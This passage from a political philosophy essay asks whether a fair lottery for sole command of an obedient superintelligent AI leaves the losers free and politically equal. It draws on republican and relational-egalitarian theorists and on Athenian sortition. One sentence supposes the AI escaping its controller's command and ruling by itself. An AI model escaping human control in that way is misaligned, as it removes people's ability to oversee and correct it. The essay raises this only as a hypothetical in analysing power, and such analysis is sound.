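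Kramer replies with the example of Barry, a large bully who won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has grovelled to him. Grovelling doesn't give Ernest a new freedom, because he was always free to grovel and then eat the apple. Barry has taken away the option of eating the apple *without* grovelling. Similarly, if Ana expects daily praise, she has closed off every combination in which Ben speaks his mind and doesn't praise her.

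This is a good answer when Ben has to keep flattering Ana. It is less convincing if he flatters her once, wins her affection for life and can then do whatever he likes. Very few combinations would remain closed to him. Kramer would presumably accept that Ben was now very free, while Pettit would call him a favoured subject.

*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit, in responding to Carter and Kramer, risks conceding that domination does not limit people's freedom if they consider it consistent with their best interests. This concession would seriously weaken the objection here, because many of the losers might think that Ana's rule was very much in their interests. Pettit would probably refuse to make it, since he holds in his 2024 chapter that a hindrance can reduce someone's freedom even if they welcome it.

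The two sides disagree about what freedom is. As Goldwater puts it, Pettit sees a conceptual connection between having the status of a free person and being free, whereas Carter and Kramer think the connection is contingent. Better evidence about Ana's character can't settle that disagreement. If her chance of being benign rises from 99% to 99.9%, Carter and Kramer have even less to worry about, but Pettit's complaint hardly changes. It might change if she were incapable of wanting to interfere, because it is unclear whether she could then interfere at will. But nobody could be sure that a human being was incapable of this.

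The disagreement may not matter much in ordinary politics. Moen argues that enforceable legal rights make interference less likely and allow people to pass the eyeball test, so both sides have reason to support much the same institutions. This agreement does not extend to a sole controller, because nobody can enforce rights against the winner. Carter and Kramer's measure could support giving command to someone of sufficiently good character, while Pettit's theory would still count that person's power as domination.

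However, their measure probably does not support *the draw*. The organisers do not screen the candidates, so the 99% figure would have to be true of people in general. Nobody has ever held this much power, so there is very little evidence about how an ordinary person would behave with it.

The risk of abuse also grows with the length of the winner's rule. Suppose the 99% is Ana's chance of remaining benign in any given year, regardless of her behavior in previous years. Her chance of remaining benign for 69 years is then 0.99<sup>69</sup>, or about 50%, and for a century it is about 37%. To have a 99% chance of remaining benign for a century, she would need to be about 99.99% reliable each year. If she ruled forever with any fixed yearly risk of abuse, she would almost certainly abuse her power eventually. Someone who cares only about the likelihood of interference therefore has a strong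 reason to object to permanent rule.

### Whether republicans worry about mere possibilities

Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher whose own theory is about social inferiority rather than freedom, makes a different objection to the republican view, which he calls "possibilism". In the passages Pettit quotes, Kolodny complains that republicans object to the existence of a counterfactual world in which a powerful person treats you badly. He thinks we should care about what happens in the actual world.

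Kolodny also argues that if the possibility of interference is enough for domination, nobody can escape it. If everyone else joined together to interfere with Ben, they would succeed. On this view, everyone else already dominates Ben, and no government could protect him from that, since a government is another group with the power to interfere.

This argument implies, strangely, that republicans would have to welcome the draw because it frees one person from domination. Before the draw, all *N* people would already be under domination, because the rest of humanity could overpower any one of them. If Ana won, she could use the superintelligence to defy everyone else, so the number of people under domination would fall from *N* to *N* − 1.

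Pettit avoids this result with his distinction between the two kinds of possibility. It is possible *that* everyone else will unite against Ben, but they haven't done so, and a group that doesn't exist can't dominate anyone. In his example, somebody walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the visitor if each knows that the others would support him in throwing the visitor out. If they don't know that they share this hostility, they might come to dominate the visitor, but they don't yet.

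Unlike a group that might form one day, Ana already exists, commands the AI, and can use it against Ben today. Pettit points out that Kolodny himself accepts that power over people consists partly in what one *can* do to them. So republicans are objecting to a fact about the actual world, and the charge of possibilism fails. This is especially clear with a sole controller, because there is no doubt about who has the power.

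Pettit's reply does not show, though, that Ben should mind this fact. Ana's kindness is also a fact about the actual world, so Kolodny could accept that her power is real and still ask why it is bad for Ben when she is so unlikely to misuse it. Pettit answers that being at someone's mercy is objectionable in itself, however unlikely the abuse. But that is premise 3 of the objection to the draw, and Pettit gives a critic who doubts it no new reason to believe it.

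The main support for the premise comes from examples such as the slave, the wife and the employee. These examples are persuasive, but in all of them people with this kind of power have often abused it. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's observation that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that each is wrong for several reasons and would still be wrong if one were taken away. Pettit uses the remark to explain why he and Kolodny can draw different lessons from the same examples. Overdetermination also makes slavery a poor test of whether domination is bad by itself. If Ana never beats, sells or insults Ben, most of what makes slavery terrible is missing from his life, and it is harder to be confident about what remains.

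## Political equality as an equal chance or as an equal say

Ben can object to the draw because it lets Ana decide everything and him nothing, whether or not unused power makes people unfree. Many democratic theorists would call this a wrong even if Ana decided well. Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, quotes Harry Brighouse's example of a kindly dictatorship that gives everyone the same material goods. Brighouse thinks this dictatorship still treats people without political influence unequally, in a way that matters morally.

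The defender answers that the draw did treat Ben as Ana's political equal, since each had the same chance of ruling the other. Whether this answer succeeds depends on what political equality requires people to have equally, and when they must have it.

### An equal chance of casting the deciding vote

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, gives the definition of political equality most favourable to choosing by lot. On his definition, each member of a group must have an "equal (chance of) influence" over the group's decisions. Including the words "chance of" allows him to defend lottery voting.

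His main worry is that majority rule can permanently exclude a minority. If three quarters of a society care only about saving money, one quarter care about beautiful streets, and the two groups disagree on four decisions, the savers win all four under majority rule. Tossing a coin each time would give each side two wins on average, which seems too generous to the smaller group. Lottery voting gives the savers three wins and the others one on average, though the smaller group still has about a 32% chance of losing all four (0.75<sup>4</sup>).

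Critics such as David Estlund object that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as a vote. Saunders agrees that fairness alone can't justify democracy, and he thinks democratic decisions must also respond to what people say they want. Lottery voting meets this requirement because every extra vote for an option raises its chance of winning.

In another of his examples, eight people split five to three on each of eight decisions, and each person gains one unit whenever they get their way. Majority rule produces 5 × 8 = 40 units, all for the same five people. If each side wins in proportion to its size, the five get their way five times each and the three get their way three times each. Everyone then gets something, but the total falls to 25 + 9 = 34 units.

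Now let the group draw one *person* to settle all eight decisions. With probability 5/8 the winner belongs to the larger side, which then gets 40 units. With probability 3/8 the winner belongs to the smaller side, which gets 24. The expected total is

5/8 × 40 + 3/8 × 24 = 34,

the same as before, and each person can still expect to get their way five or three times. But the single draw can never produce the shared result that made 34 units seem fairer than 40. One side always gets nothing.

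Besides the good odds they had in the past, Saunders also offers the losers of a ballot draw a real chance of winning the next vote, even if they are a minority that has lost every time. Ben has no such chance, because there is no next vote for him.

Saunders recommends lottery voting only within limits. It suits conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, and it works best when people trust one another and the stakes are small, as when friends choose a restaurant. He would let courts strike down options that violate rights, and he suggests giving no chance to options with less than 10% of the vote. He notes that choosing a representative raises further concerns. He also thinks inequality threatens democracy once some people effectively have no influence. His example is a person with a million votes, whereas a sole AI controller has, in effect, all the votes.

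A defender of the draw can therefore use Saunders's definition, but hardly his theory. The only advantage Saunders concedes to a single ruler is more consistent policy, since policies may not fit together when different factions win different ballot draws.

### A small chance of real power

Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, defends a lottery closer to the draw, because it picks people. In this model, which she takes from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, a random sample of citizens would replace the elected parliament. Members would serve for three years, hear from experts and deliberate together, and a new lottery would replace a third of them every year. Citizens would lose the right to vote for legislators and gain an equal chance of becoming one.

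Jakobi argues that this exchange leaves citizens at least as equal as before. In the German election she discusses, 61.5 million people could vote for 709 members of parliament, or about 86,700 voters per member, so one vote contributed about 0.0012% to electing one member. She considers an equal share of so little influence largely symbolic, and prefers an equal chance of having influence that matters. Elections also give people very unequal chances of holding office. She reports that 91% of the members of the last German parliament had a university education, compared with less than 15% of the population.

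This is a weaker argument for the draw than it may seem. The draw offers everyone an equal chance of far greater power than any legislator has, but that chance is one in eight billion. If a German parliament of 709 members worked on Guerrero's model, about 236 seats would come up each year, and someone eligible for sixty years would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of serving, which is nearly two million times better.

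A defender could reply that the smaller chance comes with more power for whoever is chosen. By this reasoning, one could cut the assembly from 709 members to seventy, then seven, then one, since each cut would make a seat rarer and more powerful. Jakobi has two reasons to stop well before one. She expects a large random assembly to resemble the population, so that people who never serve still have their attitudes represented, and she assumes that members leave and others take their places. A permanent sole controller would resemble only a small part of the population and would never be replaced.

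Jakobi also borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between *horizontal* equality, which holds among ordinary citizens, and *vertical* equality, which holds between citizens and officials. She points out that people living under a dictator are horizontally equal because none of them has any power. The draw would make its eight billion losers equal in the same way, which she rightly treats as insufficient.

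Even that equality might not last. Dworkin distinguishes *impact*, the difference people can make by their own vote or choice, from *influence*, which includes the difference they make by persuading others. After the draw, no loser has any impact. But Ana's sister, her doctor and her oldest friends can talk to her, and Ben can't. The losers would therefore have unequal influence, depending on how well they knew the winner.

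### Opportunity, and who has more of it

Democratic theorists more often ask whether people have equal *opportunities* for influence. In *Rule Over None II* and the article before it, Kolodny (2014) separates two conceptions of democracy that differ on whether lotteries are democratic. On an *equal* conception, a decision is democratic if everyone subject to it has the same opportunity to influence it, even if no one has any. Tossing a coin between two policies is then as democratic as voting on them. On a *positive* conception, everyone must also have some real opportunity to influence the decision, which a coin toss does not give them.

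Kolodny also distinguishes between absolute and relative influence. Absolute influence is how much difference a person can make to a decision, and relative influence is how this compares with the difference other people can make. In a large country, voting gives each person almost no absolute influence, as Jakobi's figures show, so democracy can't be valuable because of how much influence it gives people. But it can ensure that nobody has more influence than anybody else.

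This is the basis of Kolodny's condition of *Equal Influence*. Roughly, if people are to live as social equals, anyone subject to a political decision must have as much opportunity to influence it as anyone else, at least when nothing else tempers the hierarchy between them. The condition requires only the opportunity, so someone who could vote but stays at home has no complaint.

Choosing Ana by lot satisfies the equal conception, because nobody can influence which name is drawn, but her first order as controller violates it, because she can influence the order and Ben can't. If nobody commanded the AI, Ana and Ben would be equal again, since neither could give it orders.

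The defender might reply that Ben had an opportunity to influence Ana's orders because he had a one in eight billion chance of being the person who gave them. But theorists in this debate usually understand an opportunity as an ability. Ben has an opportunity to influence a decision if he would influence it by trying. Under lottery voting, he can raise the chance of his preferred option by marking his ballot, but he can do nothing to raise his chance of winning the draw for controller. The draw gives him a chance of acquiring the ability to influence decisions, which is different from having that ability.

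In *Replies*, Kolodny suggests two natural remedies when a society's structures make some people inferior. One is to give everyone equal influence over those structures, and the other is to change them so that they no longer give anyone greater power, authority or unmerited regard. If control of the AI is indivisible, the first remedy is unavailable. The second would mean no sole controller.

Two papers challenge Kolodny's link between political and social equality. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that inequalities of power are at best contingently connected to social inequality. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* examines the two usual arguments for an equal say and concludes that neither succeeds on its own. The first compares citizens with people in valuable relationships, such as friendships, in which neither party is in charge. The second treats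 unequal power as objectionable in itself unless something mitigates it. If these critics are right, the draw may still make Ben politically unequal, but further argument is needed to show that this makes Ana his social superior.

### Writing the law together

Wodak thinks even equal opportunity is too weak a standard for political equality. His main example is Australia, where voting is compulsory. A 1962 law gave First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections but exempted them from the duty to vote, and the exemption lasted until 1983. They could vote or stay at home without risking a fine, so in one sense they had more options than other citizens. But officials had long tried to limit their influence, and the exemption made them less likely to vote.

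If political equality means equal opportunity, this law either left everyone politically equal or wronged the citizens who had to vote. Wodak finds both conclusions implausible. He argues that political equality requires equal *actual* influence, because the state has a duty to treat citizens as equal coauthors of the law. Two researchers aren't equal coauthors of an article just because both were free to write it. If one gets discouraged and stops sending comments, an assistant who works for both should ask that researcher for comments.

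Brighouse objects to this view with the example of Julian, who loves politics, and Sandy, who would rather hone his psychic talents. It is hard to see what is wrong if Julian ends up with more influence. Wodak answers that apathy in the real world often comes from poverty and neglect, and that his principle only governs what the state does. He thinks the state should make voting compulsory for everyone but need not silence persuasive people. He defends the view without claiming to know that it is true.

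Choosing a sole author by lot does not produce coauthors, so Wodak's theory clearly counts against the lottery. But it may provide weaker grounds than the opportunity view for objecting to a well-behaved winner. Suppose Ana wins, puts every law to a referendum, requires everyone to vote and always follows the result. On the opportunity view, the inequality remains, because she could overrule the voters and they couldn't overrule her. If only exercised influence counts, everyone's influence seems equal, because Ana never uses her power to overrule them.

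Wodak could reply that Ana influences the laws every time she decides to respect a result, so they still depend more on her choices than on anyone else's. I expect most people who like the idea of coauthorship would agree. If a publisher prints whatever writers send but could rewrite it all overnight, the writers are not quite the book's authors.

### From one ballot to one ruler

The theories differ on smaller uses of chance, such as the village choosing between a well and a school by drawing a single ballot. Saunders approves of this, and Kolodny's positive conception allows it because every villager can improve the odds of the project they prefer. Wodak's view is harder to apply. Everybody takes part and the village discourages nobody, which is what he wants from a state, but only one ballot affects the result.

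In *The Enfranchisement Lottery* (2011), the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed holding a lottery before each election to exclude all but a small part of the public from voting. The people left in would meet in groups to learn about the options before they voted. He hoped this would make voters more competent while keeping them representative of the public.

Saunders's definition seems to permit choosing voters by a new lottery before every election, since everyone has an equal chance of getting a vote. Equal Influence permits it only if one counts the lottery as part of the decision, because afterwards some citizens can vote and the rest can't. Wodak's argument rules it out because he considers disenfranchisement by lottery undemocratic, even though it insults nobody in particular. A practical worry is that whoever organises the voters' lessons could steer how they vote. Jakobi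 sees the same danger in the choice of experts for Guerrero's assembly.

López-Guerra's best reply is that the excluded lose very little, because a good sample decides as the whole public would. This is true of large samples. If 52% of a country prefer one of two options, and the lessons change nobody's mind, a random sample of 10,001 people will produce a majority for the other option only about 0.003% of the time. This rises to about 34% with 101 people and 48% with one. The reply is therefore already much weaker for a sample of 101 people, and weaker still for a single ruler.

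Suppose next that one lottery takes the vote away from half the villagers for life. Nobody rigged it, and every villager faced the same risk. Saunders would presumably object, because half the village now has no influence and, like his permanent minorities, knows this before every vote. Under Equal Influence, the excluded villagers have a complaint each time the others make a decision.

Wodak uses random exclusion to argue that taking away people's votes is wrong for reasons beyond discrimination. If discrimination were the only reason, choosing the victims at random would make it acceptable. He thinks they would still have a complaint about political inequality. Some theorists, such as James Lindley Wilson, object to political procedures that express demeaning judgements about particular citizens. A lottery expresses no such judgement, so this objection can't explain what is wrong with random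 exclusion, and it can't easily explain what is wrong with choosing a sole AI controller by lot.

The defender can reasonably reply that all hundred villagers can vote, so taking the vote from half of them creates a needless inequality. Command of the AI, by assumption, can't be shared in that way, so the defender can still say that an equal chance is the only equality available.

However, this answer shows at most that the draw is the most equal way to fill the position, not that people are political equals once somebody fills it. When one villager decides everything forever, the losers in Saunders's account have no further vote, the citizens in Jakobi's have neither a representative sample nor another lottery, those in Kolodny's have less opportunity than Ana for influence on every question, and those in Wodak's are no longer coauthors. The draw satisfies political equality only if an equal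 chance is enough and people need it only once.

### Once, or whenever someone uses the power

There is a case for checking equality only once. Saunders holds that groups who accept lottery voting exchange their claim to proportionate outcomes for proportionate chances, and so accept that they may lose more than their fair share. The defender can say that Ben made the same exchange on a larger scale, so if he complained afterwards he would be demanding a second toss because he lost the first.

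Elections strengthen the defender's case, since every election also leaves some people with powers that ordinary citizens lack, such as a minister's power to sign orders. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives people good reason to prefer elected government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but that the wide discretion officials have between elections is also a problem for equality. Wodak calls representation the toughest question for his view, says the opportunity view faces it too, and is unsure whether the usual answers work. Jakobi thinks it impossible to give every citizen as much impact as an official.

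A critic who demanded perfect equality at every moment would have to condemn every government that has officials. A defender of the lottery can then ask why an election, in which rich and well-connected candidates have far better chances, should count as equal when a perfectly fair lottery does not.

The critic can accept that equality isn't required at every moment and still deny that equality on one occasion is enough. Wodak allows some inequality at any given time. Ecuador requires people between 18 and 65 to vote and makes voting optional for those slightly younger and for those older. Wodak thinks this is compatible with political equality because everyone can have equal influence over a whole lifetime. Taking turns could also equalize influence over a lifetime. But if eight billion people shared command of the AI equally over eighty years, each would have it for about a third of a second,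 so people couldn't usefully take turns at sole control of the world.

The critic can answer the point about ministers by noting that elections recur. With a five-year term, someone who votes for sixty years has twelve chances to help remove the government. With a sixty-year term, they have about one, and with a permanent term, people born afterwards have none. A defender can fairly say that going from twelve chances to one is a difference of degree, but on the positive conception of democracy, going from little opportunity to none is a difference in kind.

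The difference also affects what an official can say to someone who disagrees with a law. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) tries to justify the familiar answer that people should obey democratic laws because they all had an equal say in making them. An elected minister can give at least a weakened version of this answer, but Ana can say only that everyone once had an equal chance of becoming the lawmaker.

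*Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) gives a more direct reason to assess equality during the time people hold power. It argues that an asymmetry of power is part of what makes a relationship unequal, as between king and subject. If that is right, the relationship stays unequal for as long as the asymmetry lasts, even if it began fairly. A defender who wants to check equality only once has to deny this or hold that Ana and Ben have an unequal relationship but are still politically equal. The second option is possible, but it means that political equality has very little to do with how politics works after the first day.

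The defender could even replace the lottery with a vote in which all eight billion people elect the sole controller, with one vote each and no later elections. This would give everyone an equal say in the appointment, which the lottery does not. But if Ana won, Ben would be in the same position as if she had won by lot, since he could not influence what she does or replace her. A lottery for one-year offices, as in ancient Athens, would at least give him another chance the next year.

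## Social hierarchy and offices filled by lot

A new lottery every year would give Ben another chance, but in the meantime he would still live with Ana in charge. *Relational egalitarians* care about that because they think equality is mainly about how people stand to one another, and less about how much each person has. Elizabeth Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), and later Samuel Scheffler developed this idea against philosophers who thought equality meant compensating people for bad luck.

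Relational egalitarians would focus on the hierarchy that results when Ana wins the draw and Ben loses. Ana would be Ben's superior even if she gave him a bigger house than her own. If equality were about luck, Ben's complaint would instead be that he was unlucky in the draw.

### The claim against inferiority

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) holds that every person has a claim against being ranked below another in a social hierarchy. Such a hierarchy can consist of differences in power, authority or regard. By authority he means, roughly, power that people habitually obey. Regard is favourable treatment from others, such as courtesy and a willingness to serve one's interests.

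Kolodny's two extreme cases of social hierarchy are bondage, in which one person has power *over* another, and caste, in which one person has more power or regard *compared with* another. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a reply to critics, he imagines a society in which many drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers and none give lifts to black ones. Refusing someone a lift doesn't seem to interfere with their choices, but the white hitchhikers have a power that the black ones lack.

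Kolodny's theory therefore covers some inequalities that do not involve domination, which is another agent's power to interfere with someone at will. It also leaves out some domination, because Kolodny thinks only a human being can be someone's superior. A state can dominate Ben, but he can be inferior only to the people who run it. While Ana commands the AI, Ben can complain of inferiority to her alone. If the AI escaped her control and ruled by itself, he would presumably have no such complaint against it, however bad his situation was.

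Kolodny argues for the claim indirectly, on the grounds that many ordinary political convictions, such as the objections to corruption and discrimination, are hard to explain without it. Even a state that made everyone better off and used force only when justified would seem to owe its subjects some further justification. His explanation is that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and they have vastly more power than their subjects.

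Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, finds this argument powerful but not conclusive. Kolodny bases people's claims to a better life on familiar interests, such as the interest in flourishing, but names no comparable interest behind the claim against inferiority. Someone could therefore hold that hierarchy is bad only because it leads to oppression or damages people's self-worth, and might accept a lottery winner who did neither.

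### What makes unequal power tolerable

Many inequalities of power are harmless. Flight attendants can tell passengers to sit down, but only on the plane, and teachers can set homework but can't tell students whom to marry. Kolodny uses the term *tempering factors* for features that make an inequality of power less objectionable, or not objectionable at all.

The primary factors limit an inequality. It may be brief, confined to certain settings, restricted in what the stronger person can demand, or easy to escape. An inequality is also less objectionable if people regulate it as equals, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship, as when someone's boss is also their fellow citizen.

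A state's power is too extensive and too hard to escape for these limits to be enough, so Kolodny adds secondary factors. There must be impersonal reasons for the inequality, and officials must have no more discretion than those reasons justify. Officials should also be subject to their own decisions and answer to the public, and everyone should have equal influence over how officials use their power.

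Sharp raises the objection that equal influence seems to do very little on its own, since a million bonded labourers who elect their next master are still in bondage. He answers on Kolodny's behalf that equal influence has to be ongoing and work together with the other factors.

According to Wilson's (2024) review of the book, Kolodny thinks the public must be able to decide who holds office, constrain or overrule officials, and give them instructions that they follow. If eight billion people elected a permanent controller of the AI, they would have the first kind of control only on election day and would never have the other two.

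### How Athens kept its councillors from becoming masters

Athens shows that people can fill an office by lot without making its holder a master. Each year the Athenians drew lots for the Council of Five Hundred, taking fifty male citizens over thirty from each of the ten tribes. The council prepared business for the Assembly, where any citizen could vote, and supervised much of the city's administration.

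Councillors served for one year, and nobody could serve more than twice in his life. Over thirty years the city therefore had to fill 15,000 places with at least 7,500 different men. Councillors had to pass a public scrutiny before they took office and account for their conduct when they left.

The archons, who were senior magistrates, faced similar checks. *Let's Toss for It* describes how the Athenians at one time drew them from a shortlist and later used two rounds of lots. Before an archon took office, citizens could object to his character or record. Most of Athens's many other civic offices had only modest power.

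If the Athenians had kept the lottery but removed these other features one by one, the protections against domination would have gone with them. Without term limits, the same five hundred men would have stayed in office for life. Without the accounting, nobody could have made them answer for their actions, and without the Assembly, nobody could have rejected their proposals. If the city had then reduced the council to one seat, the winner of a fair lottery would have been a tyrant.

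Athens also shows that the other features could work without the lot. The Athenians elected their generals and let them serve as many terms as they could win. Pericles held the post for about fifteen years in a row, but in 430 BC the citizens fined him and removed him from office.

The lot and the two-term limit together stopped ambitious men from making a career of the council, and a councillor chosen by lot could hardly boast that the city had judged him better than his neighbours. But these arrangements protected only citizens. They did little for the women, slaves and resident foreigners whom the citizens ruled, and who had no seat on the council and no vote in the Assembly.

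### Modern legislatures by lot

Alexander Guerrero, whose randomly selected assemblies Jakobi defends, would divide power further than the Athenians did. He proposes replacing a single parliament with many legislatures, each responsible for one issue, such as agriculture or health care, and each with 300 members serving staggered three-year terms. A member would have one vote in 300 on one area of policy, and after three years would leave office and live under laws made by other people.

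However, Guerrero's members would not face re-election, which worries Landa and Pevnick in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* They grant that the lottery itself can be perfectly fair, and they judge it by equal opportunity for political power, a standard that favours lotteries. But they object that inequality can return after the selection, because officials are free to do favours for people who can reward them.

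Elected politicians who want another term have some reason not to offend their voters, but people chosen by lot know they will leave at the end of the term whatever they do. If a trade group becomes known for giving well-paid jobs to former officeholders, current ones have a reason to please it. They might also vote themselves higher salaries or longer terms.

Landa and Pevnick consider several remedies and find problems with each. Relying on members' sense of civic duty seems unwise when so much money is at stake. Severe punishments, which many historical lotteries used, would scare off cautious people and leave an assembly of risk-takers. Mandatory service would solve that problem but restrict freedom too much. Longer terms could help members stand up to experienced civil servants, but would also give lobbyists more time to build relationships with them.

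These arguments are about incentives, and Landa and Pevnick point out that no governments of this kind exist to study. An actual lottery-based legislature might do better or worse than they expect.

A defender of choosing the AI controller by lot could reply that perhaps nobody could bribe Ana. She will never leave office, so she won't need a job afterwards, and she won't depend on civil servants because the AI can advise her. But this independence also makes her hard to restrain, since outsiders can't influence her by withholding a job offer. The organisers have also made her term permanent, so she doesn't need to vote to extend it.

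Landa and Pevnick attribute most of the problem to officials' independence while in office, which elected officials also have. Ana has complete independence, and would have just as much if people had elected her.

### The sole controller, factor by factor

*Hierarchy and Anarchy* also lists equal consideration and equal citizenship among Kolodny's secondary factors. These concern whether the state favours some citizens over others. An Athenian councillor satisfied most of the factors in his dealings with other citizens, while a sole controller would satisfy very few.

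| Tempering factor | Athenian councillor and other citizens | Sole controller and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The inequality is brief | One year, twice at most | Permanent |
| It is confined to certain settings | Public business | Every setting the AI can reach |
| The stronger person can demand only certain things | Mostly prepares proposals and supervises officials | No limit |
| People can easily escape it | Only by leaving Athens | Nowhere to go |
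| People regulate it as equals | Yes, through the Assembly and the courts | No |
| The two are equals in another relationship | Yes, as voters in the Assembly | Perhaps as friends, while the winner allows it |
| Impersonal reasons justify it | The Assembly needs someone to prepare its business | Perhaps, if someone has to control the AI |
| The holder has no more discretion than those reasons justify | Largely | No |
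| Decisions apply to the holder too | Yes | Only if the winner chooses |
| Everyone has equal influence over decisions | Each citizen has a vote in the Assembly | No |
| The holder answers to the others | Yes, before and after taking office | No, they answer to the winner |
| The state gives everyone equal consideration | In principle, among citizens | Only if the winner chooses |
| Everyone is an equal citizen, and this limits the state | Largely, among citizens | No, since citizenship does not limit the winner |

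The row on impersonal reasons helps the defender most. If the AI must have exactly one controller, there is a reason for someone to hold the position, regardless of who it is. But that reason may justify only some of the winner's powers. It might justify using the AI to stop someone from building a dangerous rival system, though it wouldn't justify deciding where Ben lives.

A power gap does not have to pass every test. Pettit notes that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly required when enough of the other factors are present. That could help a ruler who had a short term, narrow duties and strict accountability but no voters. It doesn't help Ana much, since she lacks those limits too.

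Sharp suggests other ways to reduce the hierarchy between rulers and subjects, such as dividing power among more offices, limiting what the state can do, and making it easier to move between countries. None of these is available under a sole controller. Ben could move abroad, but Ana could give orders to the government there too.

### Whether the draw insults anyone

The defender's best reply is that winning the draw doesn't imply that the winner is better than anyone else. A hereditary king may claim that his blood makes him better than his subjects, and an elected president can at least say that voters preferred her. Ana rules only because her number was drawn, so she can make no such claim, and Ben has no reason to think less of himself for losing.

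Choosing the controller by lot has a real advantage, which Kolodny's theory can explain. Hierarchy consists partly of unequal regard, and a lottery gives nobody grounds for regarding the winner more highly. If monarchy is wrong mainly because it insults its subjects, a lottery avoids most of that wrong.

We can test the reply by imagining a town that gives every newborn a red or a blue card at random. Adults with red cards give the orders, and adults with blue cards carry their bags and get out of bed when a red-card holder rings. Everyone is taught at school that the cards are random and believes it. Nobody thinks that red people are cleverer or nobler than blue ones.

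The blue servants are still servants, even if they can't complain that the shuffle insulted them, and most people would probably think the town little better than one with hereditary castes. Knowing that the ranking is arbitrary might even make it harder to bear, since a blue servant can't tell herself there is a good reason she has to obey.

The insult explains part of what is wrong with real caste systems. Kolodny's 2025 reply includes a case in which the law punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, although both punishments deter attackers equally well. Black people are no less safe, but the law gives them a lower status. If the law instead distinguished between people with red and blue cards, it would still be unfair, but it would probably seem less degrading because it wouldn't express contempt for anyone. So the defender is right that a random hierarchy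 can be less bad than one based on supposed superiority, but randomness doesn't reduce the power of the red people over the blue ones.

Ana would probably also come to receive special regard before long. People who depend on her goodwill will be polite to her, laugh at her jokes and put her interests first. Some may decide that she didn't win by chance, since people have often taken the result of drawing lots as a sign of God's will.

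The fairness of the draw could even strengthen one part of the hierarchy, the winner's authority, which Kolodny counts as well as power. If Ana wins a lottery that the whole world has agreed to hold, many people will think they ought to obey her. The head of the laboratory would lack that authority if he seized the AI, since people might obey him out of fear while regarding him as a thief.

A defender of the lottery might feel that power gained by chance is less objectionable than power built into a society. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) discusses a distinction of this kind by the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke. A mugger who catches someone alone in a park may have power over them only until a passer-by appears. When a man threatens a woman in a sexist society, that society's norms may support his power, which doesn't disappear when the circumstances change.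 Gädeke counts only the second kind of power as domination.

Ana owes her position to luck, as the mugger does, but her power wouldn't vanish if a passer-by appeared. Gädeke cares about what sustains power, and the AI and people's habit of obeying its controller would sustain Ana's. Kolodny thinks Gädeke's theory is about social hierarchy rather than domination, but on either description, getting her power by chance doesn't make it temporary.

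### If the winner never uses the power

Suppose Ana wins the lottery for sole control of the AI and never gives it an order. On Pettit's theory, she still dominates everyone because she could start giving orders at any time.

Pettit draws a different implication from Kolodny's theory, on which greater power makes someone a superior only if they exercise or endorse it, or if the weaker person submits to it. He infers that Ana could presumably end the subordination by refusing to exercise or endorse her power. Similarly, he argues that if inferiority were the problem for Nora and Torvald, the couple in *A Doll's House*, Torvald could solve it by having entirely good intentions towards his wife, perhaps even regretting the power the law gives him.

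Icardi interprets Kolodny in a similar way. She discusses Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could do whatever he liked to a community but doesn't want to and goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally say that he dominates the community. According to Icardi, Kolodny would say that there is no relation of inferiority. In his reply to her, Kolodny disputes her description of another of his examples but doesn't mention the giant, so he neither confirms nor rejects her reading.

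The passages that Pettit quotes from *The Pecking Order* only partly support this reading. Each of the three conditions is enough by itself, and submission includes fear of how someone might use their power, or gratitude that they haven't used it. Ana can't prevent either feeling by staying in her cottage. If Ben fears what she will do next, or is grateful that she leaves him alone, he is subordinate to her. Even if only one person in a thousand felt this way, about eight million people would be subordinate to her.

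Ana would also have to do more than refrain from giving orders. In the quoted passages, endorsing a power includes welcoming it or wanting other people to think more highly of you because of it. Pettit adds that the weaker person must notice this endorsement. But the words he quotes describe only the stronger person's attitude, so Ana might count as Ben's superior if she privately enjoyed knowing what she could do to him.

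Other evidence favours Pettit's reading. He quotes Kolodny's remark that people can have equal influence because those with greater power are disposed to use it only in ways that respect that equality. On this more lenient view, the voters might have equal influence if Ana held referendums and was firmly disposed to follow the results.

Kolodny has a good reason for being lenient, since every constitution depends to some extent on people's dispositions. A president who loses an election has to leave partly because soldiers, judges and civil servants would stop obeying if the president tried to stay. But thousands of them would have to change their minds before the president could ignore the result, whereas only Ana would have to change hers. Kolodny also requires that the public be able to overrule her, and it is hard to see how it could have that ability if it lasted only as long as she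 went along with it.

Kolodny and Pettit disagree about a winner who never uses the power, but only in a narrow range of cases. They disagree only if Ana leaves the AI idle or lets the public direct it, takes no pleasure in her position, and inspires neither fear nor gratitude in the people around her. If she governs as she sees fit, even very well, she is exercising her power, which is objectionable under both theories.

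Pettit finds it odd that, on Kolodny's account, weaker people could share the blame for their own subordination because they could end their part in it by becoming indifferent or defiant. Either response would be a lot to ask of Ben. Wilson argues that people need assurance that others won't try to subordinate them, and that this assurance is built up through their dealings over time. After twenty uneventful years, Ben would have some evidence about Ana's character, but he would still be right to worry about what she might do the next year.

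## What command of a superintelligent AI adds, and whether the winner can be bound

The subjects of kings and dictators also had to worry about what their ruler might do next. But no past ruler was wholly unchecked, because rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate, and every ruler eventually died. An obedient superintelligence could end the winner's dependence on other people, and perhaps keep the winner's orders in force forever.

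### What rulers have needed from other people

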